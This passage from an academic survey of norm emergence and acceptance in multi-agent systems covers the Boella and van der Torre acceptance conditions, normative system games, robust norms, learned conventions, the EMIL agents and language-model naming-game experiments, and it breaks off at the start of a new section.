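| Ignores the norm | 100.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Fixed risk limit | 81.0% | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| n-BDI, values both equally | 87.8% | 76.8% | 66.8% |
| n-BDI, values own life more | 84.2% | 79.8% | 66.2% |
| n-BDI, values victims more | 99.9% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

The fireman that put its own life first survived about as often as the one with a fixed limit, and it rescued slightly more victims. Changing the agent's desires also changed its behaviour as expected, so a designer can choose how cautious the agent is without rewriting the norm.

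The improvement over the fixed limit is small, and better reasoning about norms may not be the cause. The n-BDI firemen also considered their distance from the door and from nearby victims, whereas the firemen with a fixed limit considered only the flames around them. A fairer test would give both the same information.

The n-BDI fireman also decides differently from the agent that Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum describe. It accepts the norm because experts consider it important, and obeys it because of what it would achieve by leaving. It never considers what would happen if all firemen followed the norm, and in these simulations it was the only fireman in the building.

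## Acceptance that depends on what others will do

The fireman in the simulations could decide whether to obey without considering other firemen. In the social delegation cycle, an agent usually benefits from a norm through what other agents do, so it has to predict their behaviour before accepting the norm. Boella and van der Torre include this prediction in their definition of acceptance.

### Two conditions for accepting a norm

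According to their definition, an agent accepts a norm if the norm meets two conditions:

- Benefit: the norm fulfils some desire that was unfulfilled without it.
- Compliance: for every other agent b, if everyone except b complies, b's best decision is to comply as well.

Every decision leaves some of an agent's desires unfulfilled, and agents rank sets of desires by importance. A decision is best if no alternative leaves a less important set unfulfilled.

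An agent checks the compliance condition only for the *other* agents, so it can accept a norm that it would break itself. But once two agents accept the norm, each has checked the other as well as everyone else, so obeying is every agent's best decision if the rest obey. This resembles quasi-stability, except that agents compare unfulfilled desires instead of guaranteed payoffs.

The norm "keep right" meets both conditions without a sanction. In the prisoner's dilemma, the norm "cooperate" meets the benefit condition but fails the compliance condition, because an agent whose partner cooperates does better by defecting. If a sanction cuts the lone defector's payoff to 2, the norm meets both conditions.

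In the five-task example, suppose the norm assigns tasks 2 and 3 to the second agent, which wants only tasks 1 and 5 done and would rather not work. Without a sanction, it will skip its own tasks. With a sanction, it has these options:

| Second agent's decision | Desires left unfulfilled |
|---|---|
| Do both tasks | Avoiding task 2, avoiding task 3 |
| Do only task 2 | Avoiding task 2, avoiding the sanction |
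| Do neither task | Avoiding the sanction |

Doing only one task is never best, because the agent works and still incurs the sanction. The agent complies if it cares more about avoiding the sanction than about avoiding both tasks. Boella and van der Torre give the agents a desire to avoid sanctions but don't say how important that desire is, so we can't tell from their example whether the agents accept the norm.

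### Benefits that don't outweigh the costs

Boella and van der Torre say that agents accept a norm "when the benefits outweigh the costs". But their benefit condition requires only one newly fulfilled desire, no matter how many others the norm frustrates.

Suppose two robots share a workshop. Each gives an importance of 1 to a clean floor, 5 to a full battery and 8 to staying switched on. The floor is dirty and both batteries are full. A new norm requires each robot to sweep half the floor every night, which drains its battery. The control system switches off any robot that refuses.

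If both robots sweep, the floor is clean, so the norm meets the benefit condition. It also meets the compliance condition, because when one robot sweeps, the other loses 5 by sweeping too but would lose 1 + 8 = 9 by refusing. Both robots therefore accept the norm, even though each gives up 5 to gain 1.

Another, smaller flaw is that the formula allows the desire to be any agent's, so a robot could accept a norm that fulfils only somebody else's desire. The explanation in words makes clear that the desire should be the accepting agent's own.

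One repair would be to compare the agent's own unfulfilled desires with and without the norm. The agent would accept the norm only if those left unfulfilled under general compliance mattered less to it. A robot in the workshop lacks only a clean floor without the norm and only a full battery with it. The battery matters more to the robot, so it would reject the norm. The repair needs no new information, because the definition of a best decision already uses this ranking of unfulfilled desires.

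Both versions require predicting what would happen without the norm. If drivers already keep right out of habit, the rule "keep right" fulfils no new desire, so they have no reason to accept it, even though it might help newcomers.

In their 2008 version, Boella and colleagues suggest a stricter test, that every equilibrium with the norm should be better than every equilibrium without it. This correctly excludes the sweeping norm. It also excludes "cooperate" if the sanction applies only to lone defectors, because joint defection remains an equilibrium. If a large enough fine applies to all defectors, "cooperate" passes. However, the test also rejects "keep right", because drivers who keep right get 1 with or without the norm, so the new equilibrium is no better than the old one. The norm improves the chance of reaching an equilibrium at all, which the test does not measure.

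### Assuming that the others will comply

Like quasi-stability, the compliance condition shows only that each agent would obey if the others did. When a sanction applies only to lone defectors, two agents can therefore both meet the condition and still defect together.

Boella and van der Torre say that their agents consider only typical cases, although in reality there are always exceptions. This simplification matters more in larger groups. If a robot is 95% sure that each of nine others will comply, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all nine comply is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. That may be too low to justify obeying a norm that is worth obeying only if everyone else does.

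Announcing that they accept a norm can help agents in some games. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a defector gets 4 if its partner cooperates and 2 if its partner defects, so an agent that plans to defect has a reason to say it accepts the norm. With the sanction on lone defectors, a defector gets 2 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by lying. An announcement is therefore easier to believe, although a careless or faulty agent could still defect after accepting the norm.

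### Acceptance or fear of sanctions

An agent can fulfil a norm without accepting it, simply to avoid the sanction. Boella and van der Torre hold that for a norm to be really effective, agents must respect it because they accept it, not just because they fear the sanction. But their definition doesn't distinguish these cases, since the sweeping robots count as accepting the norm even though they obey only to stay switched on.

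Rewards cause a similar problem. Suppose a norm obliges robots to carry boxes back and forth, and each robot that obeys gets extra battery charge. The charge fulfils a previously unfulfilled desire, so the norm meets the benefit condition even though nobody wants the boxes moved. The definition could exclude this case by counting only the desires behind the joint goal.

Ignoring the sanction altogether when judging acceptance would be too strict. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent may welcome the sanction because it deters its partner from defecting. Boella and van der Torre note that agents can treat sanctions as signs that others will do their part, or as penalties they can take in exchange for getting out of a commitment. An agent that sees the sanction as a sign may well accept the norm, while one that sees it as a way out may only be deciding whether to take the penalty.

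A better test would be to exempt one agent from the sanction and keep it for the others. If the exempt agent still obeys, it is not obeying out of fear of the sanction. An agent that cares only about the payoffs in the table would fail, because it could now get 4 by defecting. To represent an agent that passes, the model needs a further goal, such as the normative goal that Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum describe. The 2008 protocol asks agents to name the goal for which they accept a norm, but their answers are weaker evidence, because an agent that obeys out of fear can also name a goal.

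### Compliance as a move in a game

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Normative System Games*, treat the choice to comply with a norm as a move in a game. As in their work on conservative laws, a norm is a set of forbidden transitions between states. Each transition is controlled by a single agent, and the norm must leave at least one permitted transition out of every state.

Each agent has a list of goals in order of increasing importance, written in computation tree logic (CTL), which can express what happens on every possible future path or on at least one. An agent's utility is the list position of the most important goal that holds in every possible starting state. Its payoff from a norm is the change in this utility. The numbers only rank outcomes for one agent, so comparing them between agents or adding them up would be meaningless.

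In *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ågotnes (2012) has each agent decide, before the system starts, whether to commit to always complying. An agent that commits loses its forbidden transitions, so it can't obey for a while and then stop. An agent that defects keeps them. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) suggests making models that treat norms as hard constraints more flexible by giving each joint action a cost for every agent, depending on the current state. An agent could then break a norm once and bear the cost, but the paper leaves this extension to future work.

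In the main example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or hand it over. Either agent may have it at the start. Each agent has eight goals besides a trivial one, and these five matter most:

| Position | Goal |
|---|---|
| 3 | It is possible to get the resource and then keep it forever |
| 4 | It always remains possible to get the resource later |
| 6 | The agent is certain to get the resource again and again |
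| 7 | The agent is certain to reach a point from which it could keep the resource forever |
| 8 | The agent always has the resource |

Goal 7 follows the version that Ågotnes gives, because the formula printed in 2007 does not produce the published payoffs.

Without a norm, each agent's utility is 4. A selfish holder could keep the resource forever, so the other agent can't be certain of getting it. Now consider a norm that obliges the holder to hand over the resource at every step. If both agents comply, they alternate and each reaches goal 6, a gain of 2. If only the first agent complies, the second is certain to receive the resource and may then keep it. The second agent reaches goal 7 and gains 3, while the first stays at 4 and gains nothing. The payoffs are as follows, with the first agent's listed first:

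| | Second agent complies | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents are better off if both comply than if neither does, a property Ågotnes and colleagues call individual rationality. But joint compliance is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting while the other complies. The norm meets Boella and van der Torre's benefit condition but fails their compliance condition.

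The game looks like the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent that complies alone gets 0, the same as if both had defected. Every outcome except joint compliance is therefore a pure equilibrium, including the two in which only one agent complies.

An agent that complies alone can no longer keep the resource forever, so it loses goal 3. The payoff of 0 doesn't reflect this loss, because goal 4 still holds and the model assumes that agents ignore everything below the highest goal they have secured. An agent that cared about both goals would have a stronger reason not to comply alone.

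### Why an agent might want to defect

A norm removes some possible futures. This can make a goal fail if the goal requires something to happen on at least one path, but not if it requires something to hold on every path. Ågotnes and colleagues conclude that an agent with only "every path" goals never loses when a norm comes into force, and that an agent with only "some path" goals never loses when a norm is removed.

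By the same reasoning, an agent whose goals all concern every path can't lower its utility by giving up some of its own transitions, so it never gains by defecting. If every agent has only such goals, joint compliance is an equilibrium under any norm.

In the resource example, the temptation comes from goal 7, which includes the option of keeping the resource. If the agents' only nontrivial goals were 6 and 8, a lone defector would gain nothing, and the norm of handing over the resource would be stable.

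### Stable norms that harm everyone

Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm a Nash implementation if it forbids at least one transition and joint compliance is a Nash equilibrium. A program can check a given norm in polynomial time by comparing each agent's utility when everyone complies with its utility when it alone defects. Finding such a norm is harder, because the number of candidates can double with each additional transition that a norm might forbid.

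Deciding whether a Nash implementation exists is NP-complete, even with two agents. The proof turns a logical formula into a system in which each agent has a pair of transitions for every variable, one for "true" and one for "false". A norm represents a choice of truth values by forbidding one transition in each pair. The agents reach their top goals only if the norm makes the same choice for both and those values satisfy the formula. If no values satisfy it, any norm takes away something that at least one agent wants to keep, and that agent gains by defecting.

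A Nash implementation can make every agent worse off. By the published utilities, this is true of the opposite norm in the resource example, which forbids the holder from ever handing over the resource. If both agents comply, whoever starts without the resource never gets it. Since either agent may start without it, neither can be certain of even the lowest nontrivial goal, and both utilities fall from 4 to 0. Yet neither agent gains by defecting alone, because being willing to hand over the resource helps only the other agent.

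Acceptance therefore needs a benefit condition as well as a stability condition. Individual rationality is a better benefit condition than Boella and van der Torre's, because it requires each agent's overall utility to rise. Of the eight norms that forbid something in the resource example, only the norm of handing over the resource benefits both agents. That norm is not a Nash implementation, so none of the eight meets both conditions without a sanction.

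Finding a norm that meets these further requirements is still computationally hard. Deciding whether any individually rational norm exists is NP-complete even with a single agent. Deciding whether a given norm is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other norm would make every agent better off, is co-NP-complete. Ågotnes reports that deciding whether some Nash implementation achieves a designer's chosen objective is also NP-complete.

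### Norms that tolerate some violations

Some agents may not comply even with a stable norm. An announcement may fail to reach an agent, or a virus may take control of one. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, therefore study how many violations a norm can withstand. They point out that for some objectives there is no norm that everyone has an incentive to obey, and that violations in large open networks can be hard to detect and punish, especially across national borders.

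In their example, four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Person a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. They take turns to pick up or release equipment. Once a person has everything they need, a norm obliges them to release it all on the next turn. The objective is for each person to repeatedly have all the equipment they need at once.

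Both a and b must comply, because either could keep the only printer. Their compliance is not enough, since c and d could keep both scanners and leave b without one. The norm achieves its objective if a, b and at least one of c and d comply.

Ågotnes and colleagues call a group sufficient if its compliance guarantees the objective whatever the others do. A group is necessary if the norm can't succeed unless all its members comply. The norm's resilience is the number of violators it can tolerate, whoever they are. Resilience depends heavily on how scarce the equipment is:

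| Situation | Who must comply | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| All four people, with the needs above | a, b and either c or d | 0 |
| Person a has left | Any two of b, c and d | 1 |
| All four people need only a PC | Any two of the four | 2 |

Sometimes it matters which parts of a system work, not only how many. A boiler might be safe as long as one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Ågotnes and colleagues introduce a logic that can state such requirements directly, so that a program can check them.

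If the objective concerns every possible path, a program can test in polynomial time whether a group is sufficient by checking what happens when only its members comply. This test can fail when the objective is to keep some path open, because additional compliance can close that path. Suppose a norm forbids one robot to open the left door of a room and another robot to open the right door. A visitor can still leave if only one robot complies, but is trapped if both do. In general, the program therefore has to consider every larger group as well, and the problem is co-NP-complete. Designing a norm that works whenever a given reliable group complies is harder still under standard assumptions, because each candidate norm requires such a check.

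Resilience makes a norm's success less dependent on any one agent, but it can encourage free riding, as in the task that needs eight robots. If each robot has an independent 95% chance of turning up, the task succeeds about 99% of the time when the norm obliges ten robots and about 66% when it obliges eight. The designer may need a sanction to get the benefit of the extra robots.

Minimal laws involve a similar trade-off. They give agents as much freedom as possible, but Ågotnes and colleagues observe that a minimal law succeeds only if every agent it constrains complies.

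### Agents that decide in groups

The compliance condition and Nash equilibrium both depend only on what one agent gains by defecting alone, but agents may also defect together. Suppose a monitor relies on robots to report one another. A robot that breaks the norm alone can expect a fine, but two robots that agree not to report each other can both break it safely. Joint compliance can therefore be a Nash equilibrium and still break down when two robots collude.

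Coalitional compliance games model such groups. Agents earn rewards for achieving their goals while obeying the norm and incur penalties for disobeying it. If agents can share their rewards, a division is stable if no group could do better by acting separately. The core is the set of all stable divisions.

Suppose the conference organiser pays 6 to any group whose compliance is enough to keep everyone supplied, and pays no more if others comply too. In the original situation, a and b must both comply, along with either c or d. If c received 1, the other three would share only 5, but they could get 6 by leaving c out. The same holds for d, so in every stable division a and b share the whole 6.

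Once agent a has left, any two of the remaining three can earn 6. If all three comply and take 2 each, any pair has 4 and could get 6 by excluding the third. No other division of the 6 works, because giving every pair at least 6 requires a total of 9. The core is therefore empty, although the norm is now more resilient. The organiser could fix this by paying 9 when all three comply. Each would then get 3, and no pair would have a reason to break away.

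## Norms that spread by learning, imitation and recognition

In the social delegation cycle, agents have to say what they want, agree on a goal, divide the work and predict who will comply. A population can sometimes settle on a common behaviour without any of this, because each agent keeps doing what has worked for it. Researchers disagree about whether the result is a norm, and several have built simulations to find out what difference the distinction makes.

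### Repeating what has paid best

Shoham and Tennenholtz imagine robots that have worked in a factory for five years. A new set of parts arrives, and the robots can assemble them with either of two attachment widgets. Two robots that choose different widgets face a costly conversion when they have to join their parts. Neither widget existed when the robots were built, so the designer could not have told them which to use and could only have given them a general rule for learning from experience.

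In the model, a program repeatedly picks two of n agents at random to play a game with two actions. In the coordination version, the agents each get 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they don't. An agent knows only its own past actions and payoffs. Under a rule called highest cumulative reward, it switches to the other action if that action's total payoff over the remembered period is greater than the current action's total.

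For example, a robot that has used only widget A might have two matches followed by three mismatches. Its total is then 2 − 3 = −1 for A and 0 for B, so it switches to B.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that, for a certain class of games, a population using this rule will, given enough iterations, reach a convention with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, and will never leave it. The convention gives each agent at least its original maximin value, and more if some convention in the game gives more.

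The theorem also covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets −3. The agents eventually all cooperate, because defectors who meet each other lose points, which can push the total for defecting below the total for cooperating. Universal cooperation is not an equilibrium, since an agent could still gain by defecting, but once everyone cooperates the rule never leads an agent to try. A newcomer that experimented would soon discover this gain.

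The rule also depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. If drivers get 1 for passing safely and 0 for crashing, a driver that always keeps left and always crashes has a total of 0 for both left and right, so it never switches. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that their theorem relies on distinguishing positive from negative payoffs. They suggest that agents might set their own zero point using the average payoff they have received so far.

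### How fast conventions form

No rule that uses only an agent's own history can guarantee a convention among n agents in fewer than roughly n log n iterations. One reason is that an agent can't correct a wrong starting action until the program picks that agent to play. With 100 agents, it takes about 260 iterations on average just to pick every agent at least once.

In simulations of the coordination game, agents came close to this limit. After 800 iterations, when the average agent had played only 16 games, more than 85% of the 100 agents had chosen the same action in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. The same rule guarantees eventual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it was so slow that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered it useless for most practical purposes.

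They also varied how often agents reconsidered their choice and how much they remembered. Longer waits between updates only slowed the population down, even though agents that update after every game have little evidence to go on. A longer memory did not always help. When agents erased their records each time they changed action, the number of successful trials rose from 3,010 to 3,298. Agents that updated less than about once every 100 iterations did better by using only the payoffs since the last update, because older payoffs came from a population that had since changed.

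Learning agents can also form conventions in more complicated settings. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) studies agents that learn which actions bring rewards without building a model of their surroundings. The agents played a game in which they could reach many situations only by acting together. They established conventions and switched between them, even working against their own preferred outcome when coordination required it. In the social delegation cycle, agents reach such compromises by merging their desires and bargaining.

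### Is a shared habit a norm?

These experiments detect conventions by counting actions. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022) reports that an earlier researcher, Kittock, considered a norm to have emerged once at least 90% of agents chose the same action. Rosaria Conte and her colleagues would not consider a norm to have emerged even if all agents did so, on that evidence alone.

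Conte and Andrighetto (2010), in *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, define norms as prescriptive commands that agents recognise, represent and reason about. In their view, norms emerge in a society to the extent that they "immerge" in the agents' minds. The factory robots' shared choice of widget is not a norm by this definition. If they have all settled on widget A and one of them picks B, its partner loses a point, but the learning rule gives the partner no way to believe that the other robot has done wrong.

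This belief may matter even if the robots would behave the same way without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* finds that accounts based only on behaviour and accounts based only on beliefs each explain at best part of why people conform. In a survey of simulation research, Balke and colleagues treat conventions, social norms and legal norms as overlapping categories and allow a norm to pass from one to another. A habit could therefore be an early stage of a norm.

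The question is hard to settle by watching a stable population, because drivers who keep right out of habit look just like drivers who think they ought to. The difference should show when something disturbs the pattern, such as a move to a town where everyone keeps left. Drivers who only imitate others will switch sides, while those who believe in a norm may hesitate, object or try to persuade the others.

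### Agents that recognise norms

Conte's group built such agents in EMIL, a European project on how norms emerge and change. *On the Immergence of Norms* (Andrighetto, Campenni and colleagues, 2007) describes the part of the design that lets an agent recognise existing norms, conform to them and sometimes help create new ones.

An agent called EMIL-A needs two kinds of evidence before it believes in a norm. The first is a message such as "You must answer when asked" or "It is impolite not to answer when asked", which creates a candidate belief. The agent then watches what others do. If a large enough share of them answer when asked, the candidate becomes a normative belief. If no further evidence arrives within a fixed time, the agent discards the candidate. Neither an order that nobody follows nor a common habit that nobody describes as right or required produces a normative belief.

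In one set of EMIL simulations, agents moved between different social settings. Agents that recognised norms could settle stably on one behaviour, while agents that only imitated others could not. Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, report that a sudden barrier between the settings helped norm-recognising agents develop new norms. These norms did not have to match the most frequent actions, as they would if agents only copied the majority.

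Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, compared the two kinds of agent on a grid. Each agent colours the cell it stands on red, black or grey. It may try to match its neighbours or to minimise interference, which depends on the colours of the cells it can see:

| Colour chosen | Interference |
|---|---|
| Red | 2 × black cells + 0.75 × grey cells |
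| Black | 2 × red cells + 0.75 × grey cells |
| Grey | 0.75 × (red cells + black cells) |

If an agent sees four red cells, three black and one grey, red scores 6.75, black 8.75 and grey 5.25, so grey interferes least. Norm-recognising agents also have the goal of using the colour required by the most prominent norm they know, and they can send messages such as "You must use grey".

Cecconi and colleagues ran each condition 30 times. Without norm-recognising agents, the whole grid always ended up one colour, which could be any of the three. With norm-recognising agents, more cells were grey, and more runs ended with two colours, one of them always grey. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation can produce regularity but does not ensure a socially desirable result.

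Cecconi and colleagues' measure of interference doesn't quite support this. A grid of one colour has no interference, whatever the colour, while a grid of two colours has some, so by this measure the imitators did better. Cecconi and colleagues note that one might prefer grey for reasons outside the model, for instance if it stood for more sustainable behaviour, but then the agents were not pursuing the outcome that makes their world "better".

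The comparison also can't show how much the normative beliefs contributed, because only the norm-recognising agents could send messages about what others must do. These agents didn't decide whether to accept a norm, because the experiment used only EMIL-A's component for recognising norms, not its separate components for adopting and complying with them.

### Agents that internalise norms

A later version, EMIL-I-A, can come to obey a norm automatically. It keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each norm's salience, meaning how active and important the norm seems in the group. The score depends on what the agent does and sees, with these weights:

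| Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself obeys or breaks the norm | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Somebody states the norm | +0.99 |
| Somebody penalises a violator and says which norm was broken | +0.99 |
| Somebody penalises a violator without explanation | +0.33 |
| Others obey the norm | +0.33 |
| A violation goes unpunished | −0.66 |

At first, the agent weighs the costs and benefits each time it decides. Once salience reaches 1 and the agent has made the same decision at least 10 times in a row, it internalises the norm and obeys without calculating. It drops the norm if salience falls to 0 and a rival norm has a higher score.

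The designers tested EMIL-I-A in a simulated market where 50 agents needed services from one another. An agent that shared a service could do nothing else for a while, so a selfish agent would use other agents' services without sharing its own. One of the two available norms required agents to share whenever asked, and the other required them to share only if they could still provide high quality.

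Conditions changed several times during the 20,000 steps. At first a service could handle any number of clients, and the agents internalised the norm of always sharing. From step 2,000 each service was limited to three clients, and the agents switched to sharing only high-quality services. They switched back after step 5,000, when low quality became acceptable, and changed again after step 15,000, when it stopped being acceptable.

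The designers then replaced some of these agents with selfish learners, which tried random actions a quarter of the time and otherwise chose the action that had given them the highest payoff. The share of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of EMIL-I-A agents. This shows that the whole design works better than selfish learning in this market, but not that internalisation is the reason. EMIL-I-A agents also punished violators without considering the cost to themselves, while the selfish agents never punished anyone. The design therefore builds in the willingness to punish that metanorms are supposed to produce. To isolate the effect of internalisation, one would have to compare EMIL-I-A with agents that recognise and enforce norms in the same way but always calculate whether to comply.

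When no agent knew either norm at the start, none ever came to recognise them. When five of the 50 agents knew them, the norms spread through the population, and after about step 5,000 the number of agents that had known them at the start no longer mattered. EMIL-I-A shows how a population can choose between norms and pass them on, but someone has to propose the norms first.

Relying on observed behaviour can also weaken a good norm. The agents could break a norm in an emergency, as a driver might ignore a red light to let an ambulance through. Onlookers counted each case as an unpunished violation. If emergencies were frequent, the norm's salience fell and the agents went back to weighing gains and losses.

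### Learning to punish and comply

Agents can follow and enforce a norm without EMIL's detailed account of belief. Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008), in *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, simulated 100 agents in a park, half of whom littered at the start. Each agent started with 100 points. It gained 0.5 points by littering and lost 0.5 by not littering, and each act of littering took a hundredth of a point from every agent. Some of the non-litterers punished any litterer they met. A litterer stopped littering after 0 to 9 punishments, depending on how stubborn it was. An agent whose score fell below 50 changed its behaviour to survive.

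When punishers lost 0.01 points per punishment, everyone stopped littering if 25% or 50% of the agents were punishers. At 10%, littering declined at first, but then the punishers ran low on points and became litterers themselves. Larger losses had a similar effect. With 25% punishers, the norm took hold when they lost 0.1 points per punishment, the result varied from run to run at 0.5, and everyone littered at 1 or more.

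In another experiment, a public source of information, similar to a newspaper, reported how much litter there was. When the level was high, non-litterers who weren't already punishing could start. With these reports, the norm took hold even when only 10% were punishers at the start.

It is unclear how long the norm would last. Under the published payoffs, an agent that never litters loses half a point at every meeting, even in a clean park. After about 100 meetings, its score would fall below 50 and it would start littering. Savarimuthu and colleagues show that punishment can spread a behaviour, but their agents do not learn that the behaviour is worth the points they lose by it.

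In a 2022 study by Raphael Köster and colleagues, agents learned both to punish and to comply. The agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so the agents had difficulty learning what had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was also taboo and other agents punished those that ate them, because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

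A second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the agents' overall results further because it gave them more practice in enforcing rules, which helped them learn to comply. A pointless rule can therefore be useful while agents are still learning. However, the researchers chose both taboos and rewarded agents for punishing those who broke them, so the study does not explain where rules come from or why anyone would accept a loss to enforce them.

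Another reinforcement-learning design lets the content of the norm emerge as well. Each agent knows which behaviours the group punishes and learns from this to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of. A slight initial tendency to punish one behaviour then grows through a bandwagon effect into a clear norm. This motive does not favour useful norms over harmful ones. In the social delegation cycle, by contrast, a norm must at least achieve a goal that comes from the agents' desires.

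In 2024, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan described agents that assume from the start that most others follow a shared set of norms, and that infer those norms from what others do. Newcomers could quickly learn an existing population's norms. Groups whose members began with different beliefs could also converge on the same norms, so assuming that shared norms exist helps to create them.

For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a norm forbids picking apples from a certain tree. It expects a passer-by to leave the apples alone 95% of the time if the norm exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. After three passers-by leave the apples alone, the odds in favour of the norm are (0.95/0.5)³, or about 7 to 1, so the agent's confidence rises to 87%.

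But the passers-by may just dislike apples. An agent that assumes there are norms can mistake a habit for an obligation, and if it treats the habit as binding, others may learn the same mistake from it. EMIL-A is less likely to make this error because it also needs to hear somebody say what others ought to do.

### What these agents leave out of the cycle

None of these populations forms a joint goal from its members' desires. They differ more in what takes the place of the other two steps:

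| Design | Source of the norm or habit | What replaces the decision to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cumulative reward | Past payoffs | Switching to the action with the higher total |
| EMIL-A on the coloured grid | Messages confirmed by behaviour | A recognised norm directly influences the choice of colour |
| EMIL-I-A | Two norms supplied by the designers | Weighing costs and benefits, then automatic obedience |
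| Littering in the park | A rule supplied by the designers | Reforming after a fixed number of punishments |
| Taboo berries | Taboos supplied by the designers | Learning to avoid what others punish |
| Learning from public punishments | Growing patterns of punishment | A built-in motive to punish as the group does |
| Inferring shared rules | Observed compliance and violation | A built-in assumption that norms are shared |

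The first row shows that agents can achieve simple coordination without a joint goal or explicit acceptance. Where agents gain by defecting, the successful designs add something the agents did not work out themselves, such as a ready-made rule, a motive to punish or a reward for punishing. The social delegation cycle has a similar gap, since it assumes that a control system will carry out the sanctions. But it explains why agents would choose one norm over another, which a designer's choice of taboo does not.

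An agent in the full cognitive theory accepts a norm because general obedience would serve one of its goals. Of the agents in the table, EMIL-I-A comes closest to this, because it weighs a norm's consequences before internalising it. But it considers only its own costs and the risk of punishment, not what would happen if everyone obeyed. It could therefore internalise a norm that harms the whole group if others enforced it well enough.

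### Are negotiated norms quicker and easier to change?

Boella and van der Torre prefer negotiation partly because they think conventions develop slowly and are hard to change. The simulations only partly support the claim about speed. A hundred agents playing the coordination game often came close to agreement after 16 games each, without exchanging messages. Negotiation could be slower in a group of that size, because one rejection defeats a proposal and each proposer has to guess what 99 others will accept. But in the prisoner's dilemma, learning by highest cumulative reward took too long to be useful, and a negotiated norm with a sanction looks much more promising.

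These comparisons also leave out the consequences of mistakes made while learning. Sixteen mismatches are a nuisance for robots choosing a widget but unacceptable for cars choosing a side of the road. Drivers who can communicate should agree on a side before they set out.

The complaint that conventions are hard to change is more convincing. Under the highest cumulative reward rule, a population never leaves a convention once it reaches one. The theorem excludes games in which both conventions bring positive payoffs but one is better, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will find the better one. If circumstances change and the old action starts to fail, agents keep choosing it until its failures offset its past successes. An agent that remembers 50 matches with widget A, and has never tried B, needs 51 mismatches before it switches. A shorter memory would let it adapt sooner.

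Other learners are more flexible. The agents in *Model-free conventions* switched between conventions, and EMIL-I-A agents replaced one internalised norm with another when conditions changed. But EMIL-I-A agents chose only between two norms they already knew. In a test where the services' capacity shrank gradually from step 2,000, they began to change norms only after step 8,000.

People can also change shared rules without negotiating. In the opening chapter of the book that Andrighetto and colleagues edited, Balke, da Costa Pereira and others describe norms as part of a social reality that people create and change by mutual agreement. This agreement need not involve a proposal or a vote. They compare norms to money, which once meant coins of certain metals, later included promissory notes and is now mostly data in computers.

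Negotiation has a clear advantage when everyone has to change at once. Drivers can agree to move to the left on a particular morning, whereas drivers who learn separately could only get there through a period of crashes. But the protocol of the social delegation cycle gives every agent a veto. In the five-task example, the second agent could bargain its way to doing no work. If the others later wanted to divide the tasks more evenly, it could keep the old norm in force by rejecting every proposal.

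## Norm creation and acceptance among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation in a written prompt, sends the prompt to a large language model and carries out the action named in the reply. The model has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of human writing, and has usually been trained further to follow instructions. Such an agent can propose a norm in ordinary words, argue for it and vote. Most of the simulated agents described so far could not have negotiated a norm, because they could only choose among actions that a programmer had listed.

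A language-model agent's training makes its agreement to a norm hard to interpret. The agent may have judged that the norm serves its goals, but it may also be following its prompt or repeating what people usually say in similar passages of its training text.

### Conventions in a naming game

The best-known experiment concerns a convention rather than an obligation. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 agents in a group and repeatedly picked two at random. Each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points and a record of its last five interactions, but did not mention a wider group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or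 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With every model, the groups settled on a single letter, and so did groups of 200 agents. Some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. By their third interaction, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The agents nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, but they did not treat mixed histories alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing single agents that have no history would not reveal this bias.

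Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% in a Llama 3 group (one agent out of 48) to 67% in a Llama 2 group. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. Learners that follow the highest cumulative reward never leave a convention, so language-model conventions can be much less stable than theirs.

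Group size also affects which convention agents adopt. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues with four models and eleven pairs of words. As groups grew, their shared preference for one word strengthened, until every group that reached agreement chose the same one. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) finds that in groups that mix models from seven families, the stronger model's convention takes over.

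The naming game resembles the driving game, in which a norm needs no sanction. It involves little of the social delegation cycle, because the researchers supplied the goal and no agent considered whether to accept a norm.

### Have the agents read about the experiment?

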